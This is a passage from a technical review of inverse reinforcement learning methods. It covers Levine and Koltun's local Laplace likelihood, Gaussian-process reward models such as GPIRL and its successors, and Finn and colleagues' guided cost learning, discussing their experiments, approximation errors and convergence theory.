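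Each method learned from between 4 and 64 examples. In one set of tests the examples were globally optimal, and in the other they came from a local optimiser that started from random actions. The experimenters repeated each test eight times with new random starting points. To score a learned reward, they computed globally optimal paths under it from 32 new starting points and measured how much less true reward those paths earned than the best possible paths. The score therefore measured how well a method recovered the global reward, even when it had learned from local examples.

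Both versions of the local method converged to the correct policy whether the examples were globally or locally optimal, and the linear version needed fewer examples. The older methods did not converge when the examples were only locally optimal, no matter how many there were. A likely reason is that a local optimiser can leave a path on the wrong side of a pit. A model that assumes global planning may then underestimate the central peak to account for that path, and more examples of the same kind reinforce the mistake. Maximum-entropy IRL also suffered from discretisation error.

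The conditions favoured the local method. Its features suited the true reward, and the local examples had no recording noise and came from exactly the kind of expert the method assumes. As with other perfect demonstrations, the fitted weights could in principle grow without limit, but this would not have affected the scores, because they don't depend on the reward's scale.

### More links in the arm

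Another experiment used a simulated arm that moved in a plane, with an angle and a velocity for each link. As Levine and Koltun increased the number of links from two to eight, their method's processing time rose moderately and its loss changed little. The gridded maximum-entropy method became intractable beyond two links. The time taken by Dvijotham and Todorov's method grew exponentially, because it divided the actions into discrete levels. (Two further experiments, on feature choice with two links and on simulated driving, mainly concern the Gaussian-process version.)

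This is good evidence that the computation can handle 16 state dimensions. It is weaker evidence about learning complicated rewards, because the reward depended only on the position of the arm's tip and on effort. The linear version learned 26 weights regardless of the number of links in the arm.

The losses for the longest arms are also harder to interpret, because the test paths for those arms may have been only locally optimal. Levine and Koltun say they found globally optimal test paths by first solving a discretised version of the task. For an eight-link arm, a grid with even five levels per state dimension would have about 1.5×10¹¹ cells, so the grid they used must have been very coarse or covered only part of the state.

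### Real driving and noisy recordings

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, tested the local method on recordings of real cars at roundabouts. They trained on 80 trajectories of cars driving freely and 150 pairs of cars interacting at a merge, and tested on another 33 trajectories and 83 pairs. Their method estimates Z from smooth, collision-free paths that a motion planner generates once, before training. Another method in the comparison replaces Z with the exponential of the best path's reward. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

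| Measure | Wu and colleagues' sampler | Local method | Best path only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving | 0.21 m | 0.23 m | 0.29 m |
| Merging | 0.066 m | 0.14 m | 0.14 m |
| Free driving, new location | 0.74 m | 0.90 m | 0.89 m |
| Merging, new location | 0.072 m | 0.16 m | 0.17 m |
| Training time, free driving | 6 min | 60 min | 1,800 min |
| Training time, merging | 5 min | 90 min | 1,260 min |

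The local method predicted free driving almost as well as the sampler, but its error was about twice as large when cars had to merge. A merging driver can go first or give way, so good trajectories often fall into two distinct groups. Wu and colleagues' planner is designed to generate both, while the local method considers only the one the driver chose. This difference may explain part of the gap, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

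The local method had a much worse log-likelihood, at −662 for free driving compared with −239 for the sampler. This comparison is less fair, because Wu and colleagues calculated both figures using paths from their own sampler. Their printed formula for the local method also omits the factor of ½ before the curvature. If their code also omitted it, every learned weight would have been doubled, which changes the likelihood but not the predicted path.

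Wu and colleagues also found that the local method's training was sensitive to noise and to the choice of features, and that computing H caused numerical problems. Noise is a particular problem when the recording contains only positions and the engineer must infer the actions. These data contain ten positions a second. At that rate, independent errors of 1 cm in each position produce errors of about 2.4 m/s² in the estimated acceleration, which is comparable to the deceleration when a driver brakes.

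Another group of local methods uses only the slope, choosing the weights that come closest to satisfying the first-order conditions for an optimum at the recorded path. In the one-action example, minimising the slope alone would give θ = 0, so these methods need another rule to fix the scale. According to *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2025), very small amounts of noise can lead such methods to completely different weights, and earlier work proved them statistically inconsistent. The sharpness term in Levine and Koltun's score keeps the weights from collapsing to zero, but their method still takes its derivatives at the noisy recording.

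Bečanović and colleagues avoid this by searching for the weights and a noise-free path together. The path must satisfy the first-order conditions exactly while staying as close as possible to the recording. In a simulated reaching task with a two-joint arm and five candidate costs, their method tolerated very large amounts of noise and was 15 times faster than solving the forward problem for each candidate set of weights.

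The assumption of local optimality is still used outside reward learning. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), for example, uses it to infer unknown constraints on a demonstrator's movements.

### How far the Gaussian can be wrong

The approximation can be inaccurate even when the reward has a single peak. Suppose an expert tolerates small errors but strongly avoids large ones, so the reward is −θ(u − 1)⁴. For a demonstrated action of 1.2, the exact maximum-entropy likelihood is highest at θ ≈ 156. The approximation gives g = −0.032θ and H = −0.48θ, and its score is highest at θ ≈ 469, three times the exact value.

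Even if the expert follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, the approximate estimate converges to three times the true weight as the number of demonstrations grows, so the estimator is inconsistent for this reward. With only one feature, the error doesn't change the best action. But if the reward also included a quadratic penalty on a separate action, the method would recover the new penalty's weight correctly and triple the original one. An arm that later had to trade one penalty against the other would then balance them incorrectly.

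*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Laplace-based methods as a regularised least-squares fit to departures from locally optimal trajectories. This description is good when the curvature is fixed, but in Levine and Koltun's score the curvature changes with the weights and varies between demonstrations, which causes the error in the fourth-power example.

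Mathematicians have bounded the error of Laplace approximations in other settings. For logistic regression with d coefficients and n observations, *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (2024) proves that the first correction term is at most a constant times d²/n. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (2026) continues research on such bounds. The logistic-regression bound doesn't apply directly to IRL, where the sharpness of the peak depends on the scale of the reward rather than on the number of observations. It still suggests caution about movements with hundreds of action variables, because d² is already 40,000 for the two-joint arm.

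*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) calls the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation "questionable" for complex costs and uses Langevin sampling instead. The algorithm starts from an initial list of actions and repeatedly moves it towards lower cost while adding random noise. In the driving experiments, it takes 64 of these steps before comparing the resulting path with the demonstration. This removes the assumption of a Gaussian shape, but a short run of small steps can still stay near one peak of the probability distribution and miss a distant one.

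Another repair is to use more than one Gaussian. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026), which deals with the forward problem, computes the partition function from quadratic expansions around candidate trajectories and derives policies with one or several peaks. An IRL method could similarly add up one Gaussian per peak, which would correct the factor-of-two error in the example with peaks at 1 and 11. But it would first have to find the other peaks by searching for good trajectories far from the demonstration each time the reward changes.

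## Gaussian-process reward models

Levine and Koltun's local method needs only the slope and curvature of a candidate reward, so the reward can take any smooth form. The version described above uses a weighted sum of features, which limits the preferences it can represent. Suppose a driver likes speed except near police cars. With one weight on speed and another on closeness to the police, an extra 10 km/h adds the same reward everywhere. A linear reward can represent the driver's dislike of speeding near the police only if the engineer adds a feature that combines speed and closeness.

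A Gaussian process (GP) can learn such combinations from the original features. It models the reward as a smooth function of the features, so similar feature values usually have similar rewards.

### From a few reward values to a whole function

Under a GP, the function's values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, their mean is usually zero. The kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, and the usual choice in IRL is

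k(x,x′) = β exp[−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²],

where x and x′ are two lists of feature values. The number β is the variance of the reward at any one input, and λᵢ is a weight that controls how much feature i matters. If two states differ by 2 in a feature with λ = 1, and in nothing else, their rewards have a correlation of e⁻² ≈ 0.14. With λ = 0.01 the correlation is 0.98, so the reward hardly changes with that feature. An algorithm that learns the λs can therefore learn which features are irrelevant.

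The reward function is built from its values at a few inputs, called inducing points. Let u be the list of rewards at these points, K the matrix of kernel values between them, and k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each of them. The posterior mean, which is the GP's best estimate of the reward at x, is

r(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u.

This is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each inducing point.

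For example, take one feature with β = λ = 1, and suppose an algorithm has learned rewards of 0 and 1 at feature values 0 and 1. The kernel between these points is e^−½ ≈ 0.61, and K⁻¹u works out at −0.96 and 1.58, so

r(x) = −0.96 exp(−x²/2) + 1.58 exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

| Feature value | Posterior mean of the reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
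| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

The GP interpolates between the two points. At 5, it has returned to its prior mean of zero, with the full prior uncertainty. This zero reflects a lack of information, but a planner that uses only the mean can't distinguish it from a reward known to be zero. If no inducing point has feature values close to those of a collision, the collision gets about the same reward as an empty road.

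Expert demonstrations make this problem worse because experts avoid bad outcomes. Lee, Choi and Oh point out that most IRL methods lack information near regions of low reward. Their GP method also learns from negative demonstrations, which show what not to do.

### GPIRL: learning outputs that nobody observes

Ordinary GP regression starts from noisy measurements of the function. In IRL there are no measurements of the reward, only actions that depend on it indirectly. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this by treating the rewards u as unknowns and learning them together with the kernel's parameters, θ = (β, λ₁, λ₂, …). Their algorithm, GPIRL, looks for the u and θ that maximise

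P(u,θ | D) ∝ [∫ P(D | r) P(r | u,θ) dr] × P(u,θ).

Here D is the set of demonstrations and r is the list of rewards in all states. P(D | r) is the probability of the demonstrated actions under the maximum-entropy model, computed with the soft Bellman equations. P(r | u,θ) is the GP's distribution over the other rewards given those at the inducing points, and P(u,θ) is the prior.

The integral has no closed form, because the probability of each action depends on rewards in many states. Levine and colleagues replace P(r | u,θ) with its mean, as if its variance were zero. The logarithm of the objective then becomes

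log P(D | r = K_ruK⁻¹u) − ½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½log|K| + log P(θ) + constant,

where each row of K_ru is k(x)ᵀ for one state. The first term rewards agreement with the demonstrations. The second penalises reward values that the kernel makes improbable. For the two inducing points above, uᵀK⁻¹u is 1.24 if both rewards are 1, but 5.08 if they are −1 and 1. The third penalises kernels that allow very varied functions.

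Levine and colleagues justify the zero-variance approximation by noting that they would use the posterior mean anyway to predict rewards in a new environment. The approximation is exact if every state is an inducing point. Otherwise, it ignores the uncertainty shown in the last column of the table.

### Preventing degenerate solutions

In regression, the measured outputs stop the function from shrinking to zero. GPIRL has to learn the outputs, so it can shrink both the rewards and the kernel, which makes the term −½log|K| grow without limit. With a single inducing point and u = 0, for example, K is just β, and the term is 2.3 at β = 0.01 and 4.6 at β = 0.0001. A reward of zero everywhere would therefore score best, even though it wouldn't explain the demonstrations. The term also grows without limit if every λ goes to zero, because the rewards at all inducing points then have to be equal.

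GPIRL prevents this with an extra term in the prior, −½tr(K⁻²), which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. These entries become very large when the reward at one inducing point almost determines the reward at another. In the single-point example, the term is −1/(2β²), and the combined score peaks at β ≈ 1.41 and falls to about −5,000 at β = 0.01.

Two smaller additions help. The kernel treats the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, so that no two points are exactly redundant. A penalty of log(λᵢ + 1) on each feature weight λᵢ pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

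### Inducing points and restarts

GPIRL inverts K at every step of the optimisation, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. On a grid of 32 × 32 cells, using all 1,024 states as inducing points would take roughly a billion operations per inversion. Levine and colleagues instead use the states that the demonstrations visit, plus some random ones. Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps visit at most 128 states, and using 128 states instead of 1,024 reduces the work by a factor of 512.

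In principle, the number of inducing points needed depends on the complexity of the reward, not the number of states. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. But the engineer doesn't know the reward in advance, so the points have to cover the plausible feature values. The random states help because the demonstrations alone would leave out whatever the expert avoids.

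The objective generally has several local maxima when the kernel's parameters are optimised. The problem is worse with a second kernel that Levine and colleagues designed for rewards that change abruptly. This kernel passes each feature through an S-shaped curve, which stretches the region around one value and compresses the rest. If the curve becomes steep before its centre reaches the right place, the gradient with respect to the centre vanishes and the search gets stuck. Levine and colleagues therefore run the optimisation several times from random starting points, which they say was necessary to find a good solution consistently.

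GPIRL accepts continuous features but requires a finite set of states, because evaluating P(D | r) requires computing a soft value for every state. The GP makes the reward more flexible but does not make this forward problem easier, and Arenz (2013) notes in *Inverse Optimal Control* that the approach is infeasible when the state space is too large.

GPIRL also returns a point estimate of the reward function rather than a distribution over reward functions. The standard deviations in the table don't make up for this, because they are zero at the inducing points, even though the algorithm may have inferred the rewards there from a few noisy actions. Levine and colleagues suggest that the GP's variance could help a cautious policy avoid unfamiliar states or show the expert where more demonstrations are needed, but they leave this to future work.

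### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, but 30% of its actions move it in a random direction instead. The true reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of outer colour 1 and within two cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. Inner colours and any other outer colours are distractions.

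A weighted sum of the two relevant conditions cannot reproduce this reward. If a cell near colour 1 alone has a reward of −1 and a cell near both colours has a reward of +1, the weight on colour 2 must be 2. A cell near colour 2 alone would then have a reward of 2, but its reward should be 0.

The demonstrations were eight-step paths sampled from the maximum-entropy policy for the true reward. The experimenters scored each learned reward by the loss in value of its optimal policy. They also tested each reward in four new worlds with the objects rearranged, and repeated everything eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true one, and adding more distracting colours did little harm. Linear maximum-entropy IRL did worse, particularly when the features were continuous distances. FIRL, an earlier method that builds new features out of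 the given ones, also did worse, probably because it assumes an optimal expert and so treated random mistakes as deliberate choices.

The other test was a simulated three-lane highway. The agent could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The true reward favoured driving as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. GPIRL was only modestly better than the earlier methods on the training highway with discrete features, but much better on new highways. A linear reward can succeed on one highway by coincidence, for instance by penalising a lane that happens to contain most of the police, but this no longer works when the police are in other lanes.

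GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with synthetic ones of the same task. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The human result is stronger evidence for the model than the synthetic tests, in which the expert followed the model exactly. They also say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they expect linear maximum-entropy IRL to perform comparably when good linear features are available. Both tasks had finite states and actions, so neither tested continuous control.

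### Combining the GP with the local likelihood

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun extended the GP reward to continuous states and actions. They kept GPIRL's prior but replaced the soft Bellman equations with their local likelihood. The objective is the local score of each demonstration plus log P(u,θ). Because the kernel is smooth, the chain rule gives the slopes and curvatures needed for the local score. An engineer can also add linear features to the GP.

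"Gaussian" has two meanings in this method. The Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over reward functions that describes which rewards are plausible before any demonstrations are observed. The Gaussian in the Laplace approximation is a distribution over action sequences, and it describes how an expert with one particular reward would behave near one demonstration. GPIRL uses only the GP, and the linear local method uses only the Laplace approximation. Modeling the reward with a GP doesn't make the Laplace approximation more accurate.

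Levine and Koltun place the inducing points on the demonstrated paths, so the learned reward approaches zero for feature values unlike those demonstrated. The local likelihood provides no evidence about those values either. This matters less for features such as the distance to the nearest car, which takes values similar to those in the demonstrations even on roads that no demonstration visited.

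They compared the linear and GP versions on a simulated two-link arm. The true reward again had a central peak and four pits, which a linear reward could represent well using the grid of bell-shaped features from the navigation task. They then replaced the grid with just the two coordinates of the arm's tip. A linear function of two coordinates is a tilted plane, which has no peaks or pits, so the linear version failed. The two older methods in the comparison, which used discretisation, also failed, and only the GP version learned the reward. This is the clearest evidence that a GP can make up for crude features in continuous control, although the state had only four dimensions and the demonstrations were globally optimal.

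### Learning driving styles

Levine and Koltun also tested the GP version on human driving in a continuous simulator, with the accelerator, brakes and steering as the actions. It learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut in front of other cars, an evasive driver who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. The features were speed, distance from the lane centres, and bell-shaped functions around the other cars. They compared held-out human drives with the paths that the learned rewards produced from the same starting states. The times in the table are the total time spent within two car-lengths of another car.

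| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time close behind | Time close in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 kph | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 kph | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 kph | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 kph | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 kph | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 kph | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

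The learned rewards clearly separate the three styles, and the learned aggressive and evasive drivers match the human's speeds almost exactly. The learned tailgater is a weaker match, as it drove 15% slower than the human, spent more time behind other cars and never got in front of one. Its reward may have captured the main habit but missed whatever made the human occasionally overtake.

Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the experiment can only compare behaviour. It does so with three summary statistics, which leave out a lot. Levine and Koltun didn't report results for the linear version or for behavioural cloning on this task. A linear reward might have done nearly as well, because the features already described the space around each car in some detail.

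### Preference graphs and deeper models

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, developed a different GP method. They give each action its own GP and turn each observed choice into a set of preferences: the chosen action must have a higher long-run value than each alternative. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each value, the probability of preferring action a to action b in state s is

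Φ[(Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / (√2 σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution and Q is the value of taking an action and then following the observed policy.

Q is linear in the rewards because the observed policy is fixed, so the algorithm never has to solve the forward problem for a candidate reward. For a fixed kernel, finding the most probable reward is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a poor local solution. GPIRL has neither advantage, but Qiao and Beling's method requires the transition probabilities between the observed states under the observed policy, which are difficult to determine when the demonstrations cover only some of those states.

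Their method also provides a variance for the reward in a new state. It calculates this variance with the formula from ordinary regression, treating the estimated rewards as noisy measurements. The variance therefore depends on which states the demonstrations covered, not on how much the choices in those states revealed about the reward.

In small gridworlds, a learner trained with their method reached the expert's goal more often than one trained with Ng and Russell's linear method, especially when there were few demonstrations. They also tested their method on a continuous problem, in which a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. They divided the car's position and velocity into a grid of 60 or 120 states and showed the algorithm the expert's choices in half of them. The resulting policy escaped about as quickly as one based on the true reward.

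All these methods assume that states with similar features have similar rewards, which can be badly wrong. In the binary world test, every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a cell's features are the nine colours in the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one colour can change the reward from +1 to −1, while two blocks that are both worth +1 may differ in eight of their nine cells.

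*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) addressed this by stacking GPs. The first layer converts the given features into new ones, and the second maps these to rewards. In binary world, states with different rewards were mixed together in the original features but formed separate clusters in the learned ones. GPIRL and the deep version both did well in the world where they were trained, but the deep version did much better in new worlds. It also beat GPIRL on Objectworld and the highway. The states were again discrete. Training keeps some uncertainty about the hidden layer, but Jin and colleagues predict rewards from point estimates because the full calculation takes too long.

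### Keeping the whole posterior

Later methods try to keep a distribution over rewards. *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Dilkas, 2019) uses variational inference, which approximates the true posterior with the closest match from a simpler family of distributions. The algorithm learns a mean and covariance for the rewards at the inducing points instead of a single list u, and it drops the zero-variance approximation. Dilkas proves a theorem that justifies how the algorithm computes its gradient, but the theorem doesn't show that the learned rewards approach the true ones. In tests on very small problems, the learned covariances differed between clear and noisy demonstrations but did not reflect the number of demonstrations. This is a serious weakness because a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates.

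The other obstacle was scale. Chan and van der Schaar observed that Bayesian methods were generally limited to small, tabular state spaces because they had to solve a forward problem repeatedly. Their method, AVRIL, avoids this by training one neural network to output the reward's mean and variance and another to estimate the action values Q. But it keeps only a single estimate of Q, which makes its reward posterior too narrow.

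Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the GP on the optimal action values instead of the reward. Given those values, the reward follows in one step:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[max Q*(s′,a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Going the other way, from R to Q*, would require solving the forward problem. A neural network supplies the GP's mean and standard deviation, along with the features that go into its kernel. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method approximates it by one.

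Bajgar and colleagues checked their method's posterior on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. Theirs did so in 90% of states, compared with 52% for AVRIL and 89% for a slow sampling method used as the reference. The true rewards were Gaussian, which suits the method. In Lunar Lander and a highway simulator, which have continuous states, it matched the expert with fewer demonstrations than its competitors needed. It also learned two Atari games from raw pixels. No reference posterior was available for these larger tests, so they measured how well the method predicted and performed but not whether its reward intervals were accurate.

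The method still requires a finite set of actions. Computing either the likelihood or the approximate maximum means evaluating each action in turn, which would be impractical for the seven-joint arm's 1.28 billion torque combinations. The 2012 combination of a GP with the local likelihood can handle continuous actions, but it returns only a point estimate.

### Does the theory of GP regression apply?

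GP regression has a well-developed convergence theory. A posterior contracts at a given rate if nearly all its probability ends up within a distance of the true function that shrinks at that rate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a result by van der Vaart and van Zanten in which the distance is proportional to

n^(−1/(2 + p/α)),

for n observations, p inputs and a function of smoothness α, under certain conditions on the function and the kernel. This is the best rate any method can guarantee for such functions. With α = 2, halving the error takes 8 times as much data for two features and 512 times as much for 14.

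These results assume that the learner observes noisy values of the function itself. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) makes the same assumption for a related problem. It proves contraction for GPs in a setting with Bellman equations, but the data include the rewards.

Without observed rewards, the posterior may not contract to the true reward alone. For example, adding a constant to the reward in every state of a discounted problem doesn't change the probability of any demonstration, so the odds between the original and shifted rewards stay at their prior value however many demonstrations are observed. The posterior can at most contract to the set of rewards that produce the same behaviour.

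Regression theory also needs observations throughout the region where the function matters, while an expert's demonstrations concentrate on good states. Approximating the likelihood can introduce an error that more data won't remove, as when the Laplace approximation tripled the weight on a fourth-power penalty. The theory of inducing points also assumes observed outputs. For regression, Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, derive bounds on how many inducing points are needed as the data grow, but GPIRL uses a rule of thumb.

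Two results come closer to the guarantee GPIRL would need. In *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that their posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one, and say that this is the first such guarantee for Bayesian IRL. Their method doesn't use a GP and estimates the likelihood from other tasks whose rewards are known. The proof requires the data from those tasks, as well as the demonstrations, to grow without limit. It also assumes that a fixed number of bounded parameters describe the reward, and it gives no rate of concentration.

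Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, study rewards built from kernels, which are closely related to GPs. For a fixed kernel, GPIRL's penalty uᵀK⁻¹u is the squared norm of the reward function in the function space they use. They prove that gradient ascent on the likelihood converges, which GPIRL's restarts can't guarantee. But their proof is for finite sets of states and actions. It also assumes that the expert's long-run average behaviour is known exactly, so it doesn't account for the error from having a limited number of demonstrations.

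A consistency proof for GPIRL may be possible in the finite case, but Levine and colleagues don't attempt one. With fixed inducing points and a fixed kernel, the reward has finitely many parameters, so standard arguments could show convergence to the right behaviour if the true reward has that form and the optimiser finds the global maximum. A proof for the continuous version would also have to account for the bias of the Laplace approximation.

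## Neural-network rewards and learned sampling

A Gaussian process can combine features in new ways, but an engineer still has to choose the features, and the version for continuous actions also needs a model of the dynamics. Guided cost learning (Finn et al., 2016) needs neither hand-chosen features nor a dynamics model. A neural network computes the cost directly from the robot's state, and a policy trained alongside the network supplies the trajectories for estimating Z.

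The cost of one step has the form

c(s,a) = ‖A y(s) + b‖² + w‖a‖².

The network turns the state s into a list of features y(s), and training adjusts the network together with the matrix A and the vector b. The engineer fixes the weight w on squared torque. At the start, the network passes the state through unchanged, so the initial cost is an ordinary quadratic. The largest network in the simulated tests had about 16,000 parameters, compared with 290 weights for relative-entropy IRL in the ball-in-a-cup task.

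### A sampler that follows the cost

Under the maximum-entropy model, fitting the cost means minimising

L = (average cost of the demonstrations) + log Z.

The algorithm estimates Z as the average of exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) over sampled trajectories, where q is the density of the policy that produced them. The ideal q is proportional to exp(−c), because the ratio is then the same for every trajectory and a single sample gives Z exactly.

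Suppose three trajectories have costs of 0, 1 and 2, so that Z = 1 + 0.37 + 0.14 = 1.50. A uniform sampler gives ratios of 3, 1.10 and 0.41, which average 1.50 but vary widely. A sampler that picks the trajectories with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a ratio of 1.50 every time.

Computing those probabilities requires Z, but a policy can approach them by training. If p is the ideal distribution, the relative entropy of q to p is

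Σ q log(q/p) = E_q[c] − H(q) + log Z,

and Z doesn't depend on q. A policy that minimises its expected cost minus its entropy is therefore moving towards the ideal sampler. The entropy term is essential. When Finn and colleagues left it out of a point-mass test, the policy found the right average path but its trajectories had no variance.

The ideal changes whenever the cost does, so the algorithm alternates between the two:

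1. Run the current policy and add its trajectories to those from all earlier rounds. The simulated tests used five new trajectories per round.
2. Adjust the cost network to reduce L, using small random batches of demonstrations and samples.
3. Improve the policy a little under the new cost, then return to step 1.

Early IRL methods solved a full forward problem for each change to the reward. This method takes only one policy step per round, fitting a linear model of the dynamics around the latest trajectories and solving the resulting linear-quadratic problem. A limit on the relative entropy between the old and new policies keeps the policy from moving too far toward a poor early cost estimate. Each policy is a Gaussian distribution around one trajectory, so a single policy can't represent both routes around a box.

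### Weighting the samples and adding the demonstrations

To compute importance weights for samples from early and late policies, Finn and colleagues divide by each trajectory's average density under all the policies so far. This treats the whole collection as a sample from one mixed policy. Suppose an early policy produced a trajectory to which it gave a density of only 0.001, and a later policy gives it a density of 0.5. Dividing by the early policy's density alone would multiply the trajectory's contribution by 1,000. The average density is about 0.25, so dividing by that multiplies the contribution by 4.

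They also found it necessary to add demonstrations to the sample when batches were small, because L otherwise often had no lower limit. Take one demonstration with a cost of 0 and two sampled trajectories with a cost of C, and ignore the weights. Then L = −C, and the network can reduce it forever by making the sampled trajectories look worse. If the demonstration also counts as a sample,

L = log[(1 + 2e^−C)/3],

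which never falls below log(1/3) ≈ −1.10. Lowering the demonstration's cost now raises the estimate of Z as well, so the network gains nothing by exaggerating the difference. The weights require a density for the demonstrations too, which nobody knows, so Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to them.

### What the regularisers assume about the task

Thousands of parameters and a few dozen demonstrations leave the cost badly underdetermined. Finn and colleagues add two penalties to L. One applies to demonstrations and samples alike and is the sum over time of

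[(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²,

where cₜ is the learned cost of the state at step t. A movement whose cost falls through 10, 9, 8 and 7 has a penalty of 0. One whose cost goes through 10, 10, 7 and 7 has a penalty of 18. This favours costs that change smoothly, which are easier for a policy to follow downhill.

The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and is the sum of

max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)².

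Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging the cost to fall at every step. The printed formula is weaker, because it penalises only steps on which the cost rises by more than 1. Replacing −1 with +1 would penalise every step on which the cost fell by less than 1.

Both penalties suit tasks with a definite end state and steady progress towards it, such as reaching or inserting. They would suit walking poorly, because walking repeats the same states. They also add information that the demonstrations don't contain. A cost that declines evenly along a recorded movement resembles a measure of progress through that movement, whatever the operator's reasons for making it.

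The smoothness penalty improved results in all four comparisons on simulated reaching and peg insertion, and the other penalty improved them in three. Without the smoothness penalty, the arm never got the peg into the hole.

### Simulated tasks and a real robot

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative-entropy IRL and the 2013 path-integral method on three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg with a seven-joint arm whose torques were set 20 times a second. All three methods used a neural-network cost, and each was run four times on each of four starting conditions. Guided cost learning generally succeeded on harder tasks than the others could learn. However, the demonstrations came from the same policy-search method that guided cost learning uses for its sampler, so its Gaussian policies were well suited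 to imitating them.

In the tests on a PR2 robot, people gave demonstrations by guiding the arm. In one task, the robot had to place a plate in a given slot of a dish rack without breaking it. The researchers' hand-written cost function made the robot move too aggressively and crack a plate. In the other task, the robot had to pour 15 almonds into a cup that it could locate only through features learned from camera images. The score was the share of almonds that landed in the cup.

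| Task and type of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the state | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Relative-entropy IRL received at least as many samples as guided cost learning in every row. The last row suggests that the pouring task needs a more flexible cost function than a quadratic one.

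Finn and colleagues got the 84.7% figure by training the cost and policy together on the cup position used in the test. They got the 34% figure by training a new policy for a new cup position, using a cost the method had already learned. The change in position was modest, since the demonstrations had placed the cup all over a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimetres. If the network had captured what makes a pour good, the new policy should have poured about as well as the old one. It delivered about five of the 15 almonds rather than thirteen, so on this task the method had learned a policy much more successfully than a reward.

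Joint training can succeed with a poor cost function because it keeps correcting the function's errors. When the policy exploits an error, the next batch of samples contains the bad behaviour, and the network learns to penalise it. These corrections stop when joint training ends, and a new policy trained from scratch will pass through states where little data constrained the network. Finn and colleagues agree that their learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. The new policy's training may also have stopped short of the optimum, which would make the cost look worse than it was.

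The dish result is weak evidence of transfer. New policies reached other slots every time, but the dish cost received the gripper's position relative to the target slot, so moving the target barely changed the network's input. The pouring cost, by contrast, had to infer the cup's position from image features.

### Guided cost learning as an adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other: a generator, which produces artificial examples, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an example is real. If real examples have density p and artificial ones have density q, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q). *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a particular GAN, in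 which the demonstrations are the real examples and the policy is the generator.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio. A policy's density q(τ) is known, so the researchers insert it and use the maximum-entropy model for p:

D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)].

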